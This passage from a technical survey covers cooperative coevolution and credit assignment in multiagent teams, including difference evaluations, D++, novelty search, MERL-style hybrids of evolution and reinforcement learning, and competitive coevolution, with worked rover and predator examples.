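Suppose B's population consists of 60 candidates that play b2, 38 that play b1 and 2 that play b0. When a0, a1 and a2 are each paired with all 100, their best scores are 11, 7 and 6. Since a0 gets its best score with b0 and the other two get theirs with b1, one b0 and one b1 are enough to produce the same scores. Five random partners have only about a 10% chance of including b0.

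An archive is a small set of partners that the algorithm selects and keeps from one generation to the next. Scoring candidates with even a very small archive can rank them about as well as scoring them with the whole population. With five partners in each archive, two populations of 100 need about 1,000 trials per generation to score every candidate, plus the trials needed to find the right partners. *Archive-based cooperative coevolutionary algorithms* (Panait, Luke and Harrison, 2006) introduced an archive-based algorithm, iCCEA, which compared favourably with other cooperative algorithms on basic test problems.

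An archive also protects good partners from selection. In the example, b0 scores badly with most of A's population and might disappear within a few generations. If b0 stays in the archive, a0 keeps scoring 11 and can spread until b0 does well in its own population again. The archive can't help, though, before the first b0 appears, or if b0 is never paired with a0 and its value goes undetected.

In 2005, Bucci and Pollack proposed treating each partner as a separate test instead of reducing a candidate's results to one number. One candidate is better than another only if it does at least as well with every partner and better with at least one, a relation known as Pareto dominance. With b0, b1 and b2 as partners, a0 scores 11, −30 and 0; a1 scores −30, 7 and 0; and a2 scores 0, 6 and 5. None of these actions dominates another. Pareto dominance therefore gives no reason to discard a0 or to prefer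 it, so the algorithm still needs some way to choose the final team.

Biased co-evolution can also draw its ideal partner from past candidates. Colby and Tumer estimate it from a hall of fame, a store of these candidates, and combine this with difference evaluation. It is less clear how much additional trials help on larger problems. Luke, Sullivan and Abidi made this one of their main questions in *Large Scale Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Coevolution* (2011), because most of the evidence for using the maximum over many partners came from basic problems. They found that parallel versions tended to do better than sequential ones with large populations and moderately complex functions, so the order of population updates matters as well as how forgiving the score is.

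## How can one agent be credited for a team's result?

Forgiving scores protect good candidates from bad partners, but they don't separate one member's work from the rest of the team's. Suppose three rovers explore a planet with points of interest worth 10, 6 and 4, and the team earns a point's value if at least one rover observes it. Two candidates for the third rover, both from the same population, are tested in different teams. The first drives in circles while its partners observe the points worth 10 and 6. The second observes the point worth 4, but its partners get stuck and observe nothing. If fitness is the joint reward, the first candidate scores 16 and the second scores 4, so selection copies the first even though it contributed nothing.

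Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Scoring a rover by the best of several team results doesn't solve it, because a rover that does nothing also scores well when its partners are good. The problem gets harder as the team grows, because one rover's contribution in a team of 100 is small compared with how much the contributions of the other 99 vary from trial to trial.

### The team's score without the agent

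A designer could score each rover by what it observes itself. But then every rover would head for the most valuable point, where three rovers earn the team no more than one. The difference evaluation instead measures how much worse the team would have done without the agent:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ ∪ *c*ᵢ)

Here *z* is everything the agents did, *G*(*z*) is the joint reward, and *z*₋ᵢ is the part of *z* that agent *i* had no effect on. The agent's fixed replacement is *c*ᵢ, which may be a default agent or nothing. The rover that drove in circles now gets 16 − 16 = 0, and the one that observed the smallest point gets 4 − 0 = 4.

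Adrian Agogino and Kagan Tumer used this kind of credit to evolve rovers in 2004, and rovers have remained the usual test. In the common version of the task, the team's score for each point is the point's value divided by the squared distance to the closest rover. Other rovers near the point add nothing to the score.

Suppose points P and Q are worth 12 and 8 and lie 6 units apart. Rover 1 is 1 unit from P. Rover 2 is between the points, 2 units from P and 4 from Q. Rover 3 is 2 units from Q, on the side away from P. The team's score is 12/1² + 8/2² = 14.

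| Rover removed | Value from P | Value from Q | Score without it | Its credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12/2² = 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 8/4² = 0.5 | 12.5 | 1.5 |

Rover 2 gets no credit because it isn't the closest to either point. If it moves to within 1 unit of Q, the team's score rises from 14 to 20, and its own credit rises from 0 to 6. The two increases are equal because the subtracted score doesn't depend on what rover 2 does, so ∂*D*ᵢ/∂*z*ᵢ = ∂*G*/∂*z*ᵢ. An agent that raises its own credit therefore raises the team's score too, as long as the others don't change. This property is called alignment. The subtraction also removes most of what the teammates contributed, so the agent's credit depends much less on which teammates it had.

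Alignment does not cover cases where two agents change at once. If two rovers are equally close to a point, both get zero credit for it, because either would have been enough. Each could then gain by going elsewhere, but if both leave, the team loses the point. The Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, would give each of them half the credit. It averages an agent's contribution over all subsets of its teammates, and a team of 20 has more than a million subsets. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which trains teams of language models, removes only one agent at a time to avoid this computation.

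Difference evaluations don't remove relative overgeneralization by themselves. In the climbing game, if a2 is A's default action and partners are evenly mixed, a0's average falls from −6.3 to −10, a1's from −7.7 to −11.3, and a2's from 3.7 to 0. All three fall by the same amount, so a2 still leads. The subtraction makes comparisons fairer when candidates meet different partners, but here the average is misleading. *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, by Colby and Tumer, derives conditions under which this kind of credit makes agents more likely to choose the best actions.

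### Gains in teams of 10 to 100

In *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Colby and Tumer (2012) tested difference evaluations on two tasks, with one population of neural networks per agent. In the rover task, the rovers all start in the middle of a square area and have 25 steps to observe its points of interest, of which there are as many as rovers. In the scatter task, agents start together and must spread out, and the team's score is the average distance from each agent to its nearest teammate.

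They compared four versions of the algorithm. One used the joint reward as fitness, and another used the difference evaluation. The third added lenience, testing each candidate in ten teams at first and in fewer as the run went on. The fourth added a hall of fame that stored the best teams so far. It put each candidate in the place of its counterpart in the best stored team and recorded how much that team's score changed. Its fitness was

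*F*ᵢ = 0.5 × *D*ᵢ + 0.5 × (stored team's score with the candidate − stored team's score)

All three versions with difference evaluations did better than the joint reward on both tasks. The difference evaluation improved performance by up to 50%, and adding the hall of fame raised this to as much as 75%. The version with the hall of fame gained 48.7% on average, and its advantage grew with team size. Lenience made almost no difference to ten agents in the scatter task but helped more as teams got larger.

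The rover results are easier to interpret than the scatter results. In the scatter task, removing an agent from a crowded area always raises the average distance between the others, so comparing the team's score with and without that agent gives misleading credit. Colby and Tumer therefore replaced the agent with a default one that has a fixed distance of 1. But the formula they print for this task gives only the team's score with the default agent and doesn't subtract it from the actual score.

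The comparisons were also by generation, although the lenient version ran up to ten times as many trials per generation. A 2015 extension, *Fitness Function Shaping in Multiagent Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, took the amount of computation into account, and the version with the hall of fame still performed best.

The hall of fame helps only if the stored team is a good guide to the best possible one. In the climbing game, if the best team so far plays a1 and b1, a candidate that plays a0 instead of a1 lowers the team's score from 7 to −30, so this part of its fitness is −37. The bias then penalizes a0, even though the best possible team needs it.

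Later systems apply the same idea to other kinds of teams. *Co-Evolved Spiking Neural Network Ensembles via Marginal Contribution Fitness* (2026) evolves groups of neural networks that solve a task together. Each network's fitness is its average difference evaluation over all the groups it joined, so a network that only duplicates the others scores close to zero. Wilhelm and Hughes's robot swarms also rely on this kind of credit. Removing it lowered the best swarms' performance more than grouping species by body shape alone did.

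### When nobody can succeed alone

Suppose it takes three robots to lift a table, and one robot tries alone. The table doesn't move. The team scores zero with or without this robot, so its difference evaluation is zero, the same as for a robot that did nothing. Zerbel and Tumer use this example in *The Power of Suggestion* to explain why difference evaluations work poorly on what they call tightly coupled tasks.

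In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer (2019) evolved 30 rovers for a task with eight points of interest, each of which counted only if six rovers were there at the same time. The rovers scored 0 whether they were trained on the joint reward or on difference evaluations. When training started with only one rover required per point and raised the number to six in stages, the final score was 14 with difference evaluations and 9 with the joint reward. Starting with a smaller area and enlarging it worked about as well. Individual credit therefore helped only when the rovers succeeded often enough during training to receive it.

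Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, found a way to give credit before the partners arrive. The program adds *n* imaginary copies of the agent and calculates how much the team's score would rise:

*D*₊₊(*i*, *n*) = [*G*(*z* with *n* copies of agent *i*) − *G*(*z*)] / *n*

The program increases *n* until the result is no longer zero. Because the result is divided by *n*, an agent that needs one more partner gets more credit than an agent that needs five. Once enough real agents are present, extra copies add nothing and *D*₊₊ falls to zero, so the program also calculates the ordinary difference evaluation and uses whichever is higher. The table shows the result for a point that is worth 12 and needs three rovers.

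| Rovers at the point | Team earns | *D* for each | *D*₊₊ for each | Credit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12/2 = 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12/1 = 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rahmattalabi and colleagues used cooperative co-evolution to test this on 12 robots, with points that needed three or six observers, and on teams of nine robots of different types. *D*₊₊ did better than both the joint reward and ordinary difference evaluations.

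The drawback is that credit no longer always follows the team's score. Suppose a rover can either be the last one needed at a point worth 10 or wait alone at a point worth 12 that needs two rovers. It gets a credit of 10 for the first choice and 12 for the second, although the team scores nothing while it waits. Waiting helps the team only if a partner eventually comes. In Zerbel and Tumer's surveillance task, a hexagonal building needs six observers and a triangular one needs three, so a robot waiting at the hexagon is much less likely to get enough partners. Zerbel and Tumer let a supervisor choose the imaginary partners. It can suggest useless ones at the hexagon, which reduces the robot's *D*₊₊ there to zero, and helpful ones at the triangle. Teams with these suggestions learned the preferred behaviour more reliably.

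*D*₊₊ also assumes that a copy of the agent is the right kind of partner. If a point needs a camera and a drill, another camera doesn't help. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer found that agents using the standard version failed to coordinate in such a task, although mixed teams had coordinated in the original experiments. They let each agent learn which types of imaginary partner had produced credit before, and this worked over 40% better than choosing types at random. They trained their agents with gradient methods, not evolution, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

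### Agents that serve in several teams

A rover may have to join different teams and take on a different role in each. In *Fitness Shaping For Multiple Teams*, Cook and Tumer (2022) add up an agent's difference evaluations across all its teams. The agent's actions in one team don't affect another team's score, so the sum is still aligned with the total score of all the teams.

In their task, six points of interest have values from 0.1 to 1, and each needs two rovers present at the end of the trial. Five rovers can form five different teams of four. A team gets the highest possible score, 1.8, by sending two rovers to each of the two most valuable points. With the summed difference evaluations, all five teams reached this score in some runs. One rover, for example, learned to go to the most valuable point unless two others were already heading there, in which case it went to the second most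 valuable.

Rovers trained on the sum of the joint rewards never reached the maximum in all the teams and settled on less valuable points. Cook and Tumer also tried training with one randomly chosen team at a time. This worked much worse, especially with many teams, because an agent's credit then changes with every new set of partners.

Nine rovers can form 84 teams of six. Rovers trained in 42 randomly chosen teams performed about as well across all 84 as rovers trained in every team. Training in 21 teams gave about 90% of that performance, but with ten, performance fell sharply. Cook and Tumer attribute the success with fewer teams to each rover needing only about three behaviours, one for each of the three most valuable points. The teams left out of training were new combinations of familiar rovers, so this was an easier test than working with unfamiliar ones.

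### A test with real boats

Difference evaluations have also helped train robots for use outside the laboratory. Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, evolved teams of four and eight autonomous boats to rescue swimmers. The joint reward is the number of swimmers that at least one boat reaches. If two boats reach the same swimmer, neither gets credit, which encourages them to spread out.

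Each boat had its own population of 50 neural networks, and each team trained on 30,000 simulated missions. Selection used both the team's score and the difference evaluations. The researchers then tested the boats in a 100 by 60 metre area of a river. The swimmers were only positions in the software, but the currents and the risk of collision were real. Hand-written rules for right of way and staying in the area ran alongside the evolved networks, and a safety filter could override both to prevent a collision.

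For comparison, the same boats also used a simple hand-designed strategy, in which each boat steers towards the centre of all the swimmers it can sense. The table gives the results for eight boats and 40 swimmers.

| Trial | Strategy | Rescued in 300 seconds | Seconds to rescue all 40 | Total distance in metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand-designed | 40 | 244 | 2,704 |
| 1 | Evolved | 38 | 475 | 2,403 |
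| 2 | Hand-designed | 39 | 390 | 3,647 |
| 2 | Evolved | 36 | 593 | 2,952 |
| 3 | Hand-designed | 36 | 346 | 2,321 |
| 3 | Evolved | 37 | 442 | 1,593 |

Gonzalez and colleagues consider the two strategies comparable and attribute the shorter distances to the difference evaluation. But in all three trials, the evolved teams took longer to rescue everyone. The hand-designed strategy always set the speed at 1 metre per second, while the evolved networks could choose any speed up to that. Slower driving may therefore explain part of the reduction in distance. With four boats, the evolved team covered less distance in only two of four comparisons.

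The evolved behaviour did better in a simulation with four rescue boats and eight others that got in their way, where a separately trained team rescued more swimmers with fewer near misses than the hand-designed strategy. The tests show that behaviour evolved with difference evaluations can work on real boats, but not how much the difference evaluations contributed, because none of the tests included a team trained on the joint reward alone.

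### What the calculation requires

To calculate an agent's credit exactly, the program needs the state of the whole system, every agent's actions, and a rule for how the team's score depends on both. This is easy in the rover simulations, where the program only has to look up the second-closest rover. *D*₊₊ requires more, because the scoring rule must also correctly score agents that don't exist. In effect, the designer has to know in advance how many robots each job takes.

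If there is no such shortcut, the program has to evaluate the team again with each member removed in turn. For Cook and Tumer's 84 teams of six, this means 588 evaluations instead of 84. When they gave both methods the same number of evaluations in smaller experiments, the joint reward led to faster progress at first but levelled off at a lower score. The joint reward may therefore be the better choice when only a few evaluations can be run.

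The program can delete an agent from the record of a trial or run the trial again without it, and the results may differ. Suppose one predator chases the prey into another. If the program deletes the chaser's track from the record, the prey still runs into the second predator, so the chaser gets no credit. If it runs the hunt again without the chaser, the prey may escape. Gonzalez and colleagues deleted tracks, which takes little computation but misses this kind of help. *Indirect Credit Assignment in a Multiagent System*, by Gonzalez, Viswanathan and Tumer, proposes a variant called D-Indirect that also credits indirect help.

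A team of physical robots often cannot rerun a task under the same conditions, because nobody can restore a river, for example, to its earlier state. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that methods for language-model agents inherited this limitation, even though a program can replay a language-model team's work from a chosen point.

If neither option is available, agents can estimate their credit. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, 2016), each agent knows only its own situation, its own action and the team's score. It learns to predict the team's score from its situation and action. Its estimated credit is the actual score minus the score it predicts for a default situation and action.

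With ten rovers, this method achieved 88% of the performance of exact difference evaluations and was 23% better than the joint reward. With 100 rovers, the figures were 79% and 49%. The estimates are poor early on, while the other agents' behaviour is still changing, and alignment is no longer certain. In a million random situations, the prediction agreed with the true direction of change 94% of the time with ten rovers and 78% with 100. The researchers also tested evolved controllers on five wheeled robots, with ten people standing in as points of interest. The robots observed nine of the people, and then all ten after the people moved.

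### Changing fewer agents at a time

Fontbonne, Maudet and Bredeche (2023), in *Adaptive Team Cooperative Co-Evolution for a Multi-Rover Distribution Problem*, avoid imaginary teams by giving each of their four rovers one current controller. In every round, the program mutates *k* of the controllers and keeps the changes if the team's score doesn't fall. If *k* is 1, the rover that changed must be responsible for any improvement. If *k* is larger, a harmful change can survive alongside a good one, but two rovers can also switch to a new plan together.

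The four rovers start in the middle of a circle of ten points. In the first task, each point gives the team 1 if any rover reaches it, so the maximum score is 4. In the second, two of the points each give 3, but only if two rovers reach the same one, so the maximum is 6. If the rovers are at four separate points worth 1 each, one has to move to a point that needs two rovers before another can join it there. The score drops from 4 to 3 when the first rover moves, then rises to 5 when the second joins it. The table shows how many of 16 runs reached the maximum.

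| Controllers changed at once | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One controller shared by all four rovers | 1 | 0 |

Changing one controller at a time was about twice as fast as changing two in the first task, but slower in the second. I was surprising that changing one at a time reached 6 at all, because the task seemed to require two rovers to switch at the same moment. Fontbonne and colleagues examined the rovers' paths and found that a mutation in one rover can also change where another goes, because each rover senses the others. In one run, a single mutation brought two rovers to the same shared point.

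Keeping changes that left the score the same also helped, because they let the rovers drift into arrangements from which a single mutation could succeed. When the program kept only improvements, most runs that changed one controller at a time got stuck at 4, and only one reached 5.

Since the best *k* depends on the task, Fontbonne and colleagues also had a bandit algorithm choose it during the run, by trying several values and gradually favouring those that worked well. This did nearly as well as the best fixed *k* on both tasks, though it took somewhat longer. The designer no longer has to know how many agents must change together, and the program needs only the team's score.

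## What helps a search that has stopped improving?

Keeping changes that leave the score the same lets a search drift, but the drift is random. Novelty search directs it by rewarding candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. Another remedy combines evolution with gradient-based reinforcement learning, which can teach each agent basic skills while evolution selects for teamwork. Both methods leave the team's scoring unchanged, so the same team still counts as best.

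### Scoring a team by how unusual it is

Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search in 2008 for ordinary evolution. It requires a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that records what a candidate did in a trial. The novelty score of a candidate *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / *k*

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the candidates whose behaviour was most like that of *x*. They come from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates.

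Suppose four teams of predators have each failed to catch a prey. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each team: how far the predators were from the prey at the end, and how far they were from one another. With *k* = 2, the novelty scores are:

| Team | Distance from prey | Distance from one another | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
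| 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.66 |

The first three teams chased the prey in a pack. Team 4 spread out and ended farthest from the prey, so a fitness function that rewards closeness would rank it last, even though predators that are no faster than their prey have to spread out to trap it. Novelty ranks it first. If two more teams then score (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.7), the novelty of team 4 drops to 0.10. Novelty therefore doesn't favor any arrangement for long, even a stable one.

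In *Novelty Driven Cooperative Coevolution*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2017) applied this idea to teams whose members evolve in separate populations. They tried three versions, which scored a candidate's novelty by the behaviour of its whole team, by its own behaviour within the team, or by both. Each version also used the team's fitness, and selection compared candidates by Pareto dominance instead of adding the scores. Team 4 would survive however low its fitness, because no other team matches it on novelty.

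### Novel teams or novel individuals?

Gomes and colleagues' main task was a hunt by three predators that couldn't sense one another. The arena had no walls, and the prey escaped if it left. The prey stayed still until a predator came within a certain distance, then fled at least as fast as the predators could run. The researchers made the task harder by raising this distance from 4 to 13 units, so the prey reacted sooner and had more room to get away.

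They tested two other tasks. In one, two rovers had to find rocks and use different tools on the same rock at the same time. In the other, four shepherds had to keep two foxes away from a sheep while driving it into a pen. The table compares the versions over 30 runs per setting.

| Selection used | Predators | Rovers | Shepherds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team fitness only | Reliable only at the easiest setting | Some runs did well, others collected nothing | Failed to bring the sheep to the pen |
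| Fitness and team novelty | Reliable at every setting | Collected at least three of eight rocks | Brought the sheep into the pen |
| Fitness and both kinds of novelty | Worse than team novelty | Worse than team novelty | As good as team novelty |
| Fitness and individual novelty | Unreliable even at the easiest setting | Worse than team novelty | Worse than team novelty |

These ratings are based on the spread of the best scores, not on how many runs escaped a poor arrangement. Gomes and colleagues also measured how much the best team's behaviour varied from one generation to the next. With fitness alone, the best predator teams' behaviour changed little except at the easiest setting. With team novelty, the teams sometimes settled on a poor plan for a while but eventually left it.

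Individual novelty produced more varied individuals, but not more varied teams. Gomes and colleagues suggest that when every population keeps changing, none has time to adapt to the others. Team novelty lets a population stay with one kind of behaviour as long as the team does something new. The shepherds may be an exception because each can do its own job, such as chasing one fox, without much help.

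Gomes and colleagues also tested each candidate with additional random partners and kept its best result, but this did not have the same effect. It helped teams of two predators. For teams of three, it made no significant difference at one setting and could make results worse at the other three, even though each run used more trials. A third population greatly increases the number of possible teams, so a few random partners cover only a small share of them. The prey's starting position also varied, so keeping the best result may have rewarded luck.

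### What novelty can and can't find

Novelty search can give a team's designer several solutions instead of one. At the easiest setting, fitness alone did about as well as team novelty, but every run with it ended in the same two neighbouring regions of a map of team behaviours. Team novelty found good teams in several regions, including teams in which only two of the three predators chased the prey. It also worked with teams of up to seven predators. Adding predators never lowered the score, and at the two hardest settings it always raised it.

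Gomes and colleagues then selected for team novelty alone. This was never significantly worse than selecting for fitness alone, and it was better at two of the four settings, but combining novelty and fitness worked best throughout. Selecting for novelty could still favour success because one of the four numbers in the behaviour description recorded whether the team had caught the prey, so a team that caught it for the first time was also novel.

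The method therefore depends heavily on what the description includes. If it leaves out how far apart the predators are, team 4 looks much more like the others and loses most of its advantage. If it includes too much, such as the exact path of every predator, the search can keep finding new ways to miss the prey. Variety alone also isn't enough. When the search used only fitness, the best rover teams varied a good deal, but nearly all of them were in a region far from the good solutions. Gomes and colleagues chose a few features that seemed relevant to each task and didn't compare them with other choices.

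Novelty may also fail to help in the climbing game, a problem the robot tasks don't reveal. Suppose the populations have settled on a1 and b1. Novelty may keep a0 in A's population, but the method picks each population's partner by fitness, so a0 always meets b1, b0 always meets a1, and a0 and b0, the pair worth 11, are never tried together. The predators probably escaped because there are many intermediate behaviours between a poor hunt and a good one, and the climbing game has none. When Gomes and colleagues selected for novelty alone, they also used the most novel candidate as the partner, which could bring a0 and b0 together.

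### Evolution for the team, gradients for its members

Novelty also doesn't help much if the agents can't yet steer. A gradient-based learner can acquire skills like steering quickly. It works out how a small change to each weight in a neural network would affect the expected reward, then adjusts all the weights to raise that reward. This requires dense rewards, which come at nearly every step, but a team's reward is often sparse and comes only when several agents have already done the right thing together.

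*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with two rovers and two points of interest, both of which the team has to observe. Rover 1 can reach either point but is closer to point 2, and rover 2 can reach only point 2. Each rover also gets an individual reward for being near its closest point, so rover 1 has an incentive to go to point 2 even though the team needs it at point 1.

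A gradient method trained on the team's reward learned nothing useful, because that reward was too rare. When the method learned from a mixture of both rewards, the rovers could navigate, but rover 1 went to point 2. Evolution on the team's reward also got stuck with rover 1 going to point 2, because that point is closer and random changes are much more likely to lead rover 1 there.

Their method, MERL, keeps the two rewards apart:

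1. Evolution runs a population of ten teams and scores each one only by the team's reward.
2. The program stores what every agent observed and did in these trials, along with its individual reward.
3. A separate team learns from this store by gradients, using only the individual rewards.
4. From time to time, a copy of the separate team replaces the weakest team in the population.

If the copy drives well but coordinates badly, selection either discards it or keeps the descendants that use its driving skill to help the team, so nobody has to decide in advance how to weight each reward.

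MERL evolves whole teams in one population, so it isn't a cooperative co-evolutionary algorithm. Each team is one network with shared lower layers and a separate output for each agent. Selection keeps or rejects each team as a whole, which removes one cause of relative overgeneralization.

### Where the combination helped

Khadka and colleagues compared MERL with evolution alone and with two gradient methods, MADDPG and MATD3. Both gradient methods use a second network, the critic, which estimates how good the agents' actions are and has access to all their observations during training. The researchers ran each comparison five times and counted every step taken by every team in the population.

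In the predator task, the prey was 30% or 100% faster than the predators and also learned. In the deception task, agents had to cover several points so that an opponent couldn't tell which was the target. In Keep-Away, agents had to reach a target while an opponent pushed them back. In the rover task, one, three or seven rovers had to be at a point together to observe it.

| Task | MERL | Evolution alone | Gradient methods | Learned teams copied into the population |
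|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators | Best | Approached MERL slowly | Worse | Often survived selection |
| Deception | Best | Equally good in the end, but slower | Declined as the opponent learned | Often survived at first |
| Keep-Away | Second | Slightly better than MERL | Failed | Almost never survived |
| Rovers | Best | Fell off quickly when more than three had to meet | Fell off in the same way | Often survived at first |

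The strongest evidence for MERL comes from the rover task. MERL still learned when seven rovers had to meet to observe a point, without the imaginary partners that *D*₊₊ uses to give rovers credit for waiting. When three had to meet, one team trained by MERL formed two groups of three and observed three of the four points. A team trained by MADDPG on mixed rewards reached individual points but observed none, because the rovers didn't gather. Khadka and colleagues also tried MATD3 with various weights for mixing the rewards, and none worked.

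MERL's division of labour helps little in Keep-Away. The team reward is the sum of the individual rewards, so the individual rewards are no easier to learn from than the team reward. Selection discarded nearly all the learned teams, which slowed MERL somewhat but did no lasting harm.

The comparison with gradient methods wasn't entirely even. On the rover task, MERL's learner used a discount factor of 0.5 and the others used 0.97, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for 0.1% of its value in MERL and 74% in the others. Khadka and colleagues also didn't test separate populations with the same kind of help, so we can't tell whether MERL's single population of whole teams mattered.

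### Novelty for the learner, fitness for the team

MERL still needs individual rewards that help agents learn useful behavior. A reward for approaching the closest point can keep all the rovers in the same area. *Novelty Seeking Multiagent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2023) instead rewards the gradient learner for exploring, while evolution still selects teams by their score.

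The reward is 1 divided by the number of times the rover has made the same observation in the current trial. The first occurrence earns 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Near a point worth 5, the program multiplies these rewards by 5, so a rover gains from finding the point and then has a growing incentive to move on. To count repeated observations, the program reduces each sensor reading to whether the sensor detects something.

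In one test, 15 rovers had to observe six points, each of which needed five rovers. Three of the points were on an inner circle, and the other three, which were worth more, were on an outer circle. Teams given the exploration reward earned on average 40% of the available value. Teams rewarded for approaching the closest point earned 5% and mostly stayed near the centre, but they did better than the exploration teams when a point needed only one or two rovers.

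Individual novelty was harmful in Gomes's predators, where it determined which predators survived and so kept every population changing. Aydeniz and colleagues' method uses novelty only to train the learner, and evolution keeps the explorers that turn out to make a good team. The kind of novelty also differs, since a rover has to vary its observations within a trial but doesn't have to differ from other candidates.

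The description also mattered here. Aydeniz and colleagues also tried replacing their simple yes-or-no description with a neural network that learns how to compare observations. The network worked when one rover could score a point alone but failed when scoring required rovers to meet.

### Later hybrids

Other researchers changed what evolution searches. Networks are hard to evolve because a small change to the weights can change behaviour greatly, and a child that gets half its weights from each parent may behave like neither. In *RACE* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2023), all teams share most of each agent's network, and this shared part is trained by gradients. Evolution changes only the last layer. If the shared part produces 64 numbers and the agent has five actions, that layer has 325 weights, including biases. Crossover swaps whole agents between teams, so a child team inherits complete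 behaviours. *RACE* improved on the gradient methods it builds on, both in StarCraft battles and on simulated bodies whose joints are controlled by different agents.

Hu, Liu and Yao (2024) returned to splitting the problem into parts in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning via Cooperative Coevolution*. In each generation, their method, CoERL, randomly divides the weights of one network into two to four groups. It makes random changes to one group while the rest stay fixed, then moves that group towards the changes that scored well. A gradient learner then uses the experience from these trials to improve the whole network.

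On six simulated walking and swimming tasks, CoERL compared well with competing methods and converged better than they did on four. This supports the idea that changing one part at a time helps with large networks, as it did with Jansen and Wiegand's bit strings. It is weaker evidence about teams, because each task had a single body and the parts were groups of weights, not agents with their own observations.

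More recent hybrids involve several agents. *Multi-Agent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning Based on Cooperative Games* (2025) keeps MERL's division between team and individual rewards, but uses a cooperative game between evolution and reinforcement learning to determine when both work on the same policy. The combination did better than either method alone. *CCL* (2025) evolves the training tasks and trains the agents entirely with a gradient method. Its fitness function favours tasks of moderate difficulty, whereas Hillis's parasites scored higher the harder they were. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), evolution adds exploration and gradually makes the opponents harder. Its teams won more often in simulation and learned faster than teams trained with the baseline methods.

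### How does evolution compare with gradient methods?

Evolution's main drawback is the number of trials it needs. According to the survey *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it often needs 100 to 1,000 times as much experience as reinforcement learning. If six rovers act for 50 steps, evolution gets one score from the trial, while a gradient learner gets 300 records of an observation, an action and its result, and can use each many times.

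More trials don't necessarily take more time, because each trial is independent and evolution can easily spread them over many machines. If evolution needs 100 times as many trials as a gradient learner, 100 machines can run them in roughly the time one machine would take to run the gradient learner's. But gradient methods can use many machines too, and extra machines don't help if the trials need real boats on a river.

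People often recommend evolution for sparse rewards, but the evidence is mixed because "sparse" can mean either that rewards come late or that few trials earn one. Late rewards are not a problem for evolution if most trials produce one, because it uses only the total reward from each trial. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) chose evolution for this reason in a task where agents incur a penalty only when they collide, and evolution outperformed the gradient-based alternatives. When almost no team ever earns the reward, selection has nothing to act on, much as in loss of gradient. This is why evolution alone failed when many rovers had to meet.

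The size of the network also matters. In *Near-Driven Autonomous Rover Navigation in Complex Environments* (2025), an evolved network with 50 weights came within a few percentage points of a gradient-trained one with more than 10,000. That test used a single simulated robot, on a task that a tiny network could handle. For large networks, *Evasive Active Hypothesis Testing with Deep Neuroevolution* (2024) says that storing all the weights in each candidate is usually impractical. *EvoRL* (2025), a system that runs both evolutionary and gradient-based methods on graphics processors, says that evolution typically scores below the best gradient methods.

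According to the survey, evolution also has an advantage specific to teams. When several gradient learners train together, each one's partners keep changing, so what it has learned about them goes out of date. Evolution avoids this problem if it scores complete teams, as MERL does, but not if each agent has a separate population.

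## Can competition between teams teach coordination within them?

Teams that train against each other can learn to work together without any reward for doing so. In three well-known experiments, agents learned to pass a ball, guard a base or build a shelter as a team. The task gets harder as the opponents improve, so researchers don't have to plan a series of stages the way Yong and Miikkulainen did for their predators. But competing teams can also cycle through the same strategies without getting better, and they can stop learning when one side wins every match.

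### The arms-race argument

Suppose three pairs of footballers play against two kinds of opponents and win the following shares of their matches:

| Pair | Untrained opponents | Skilled opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Each player dribbles alone | 90% | 20% |
| The players pass clumsily | 70% | 30% |
| The players pass well | 90% | 60% |

Against untrained opponents, dribbling works better than clumsy passing and as well as good passing, so selection does not favour passing. Once the opponents learn to tackle, even clumsy passing works better than dribbling, and pairs that pass spread through the population. These pairs are harder to beat, so selection begins to favour coordination among their opponents too.

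The argument depends on how often the clumsy pair wins. If it won only 10% of its matches against skilled opponents, a pair that started to pass would do worse than before, and selection would remove it. The climbing game has the same problem. Stronger opponents make good teamwork more valuable, but selection can lead to it only if each step along the way wins more matches.

### Population-based training in Capture the Flag

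In Capture the Flag, each team tries to carry the other's flag to its own base, and a capture counts only if the team's own flag is safe there. A player who is tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their own base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play the game in a version of the video game Quake III Arena, two against two, on random maps. The agents saw only the pixels on their screens and their game points.

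A game lasts five minutes, in which each player takes 4,500 actions. An agent that played against itself and was rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as capturing a flag. They used population-based training to find out how much each event should count:

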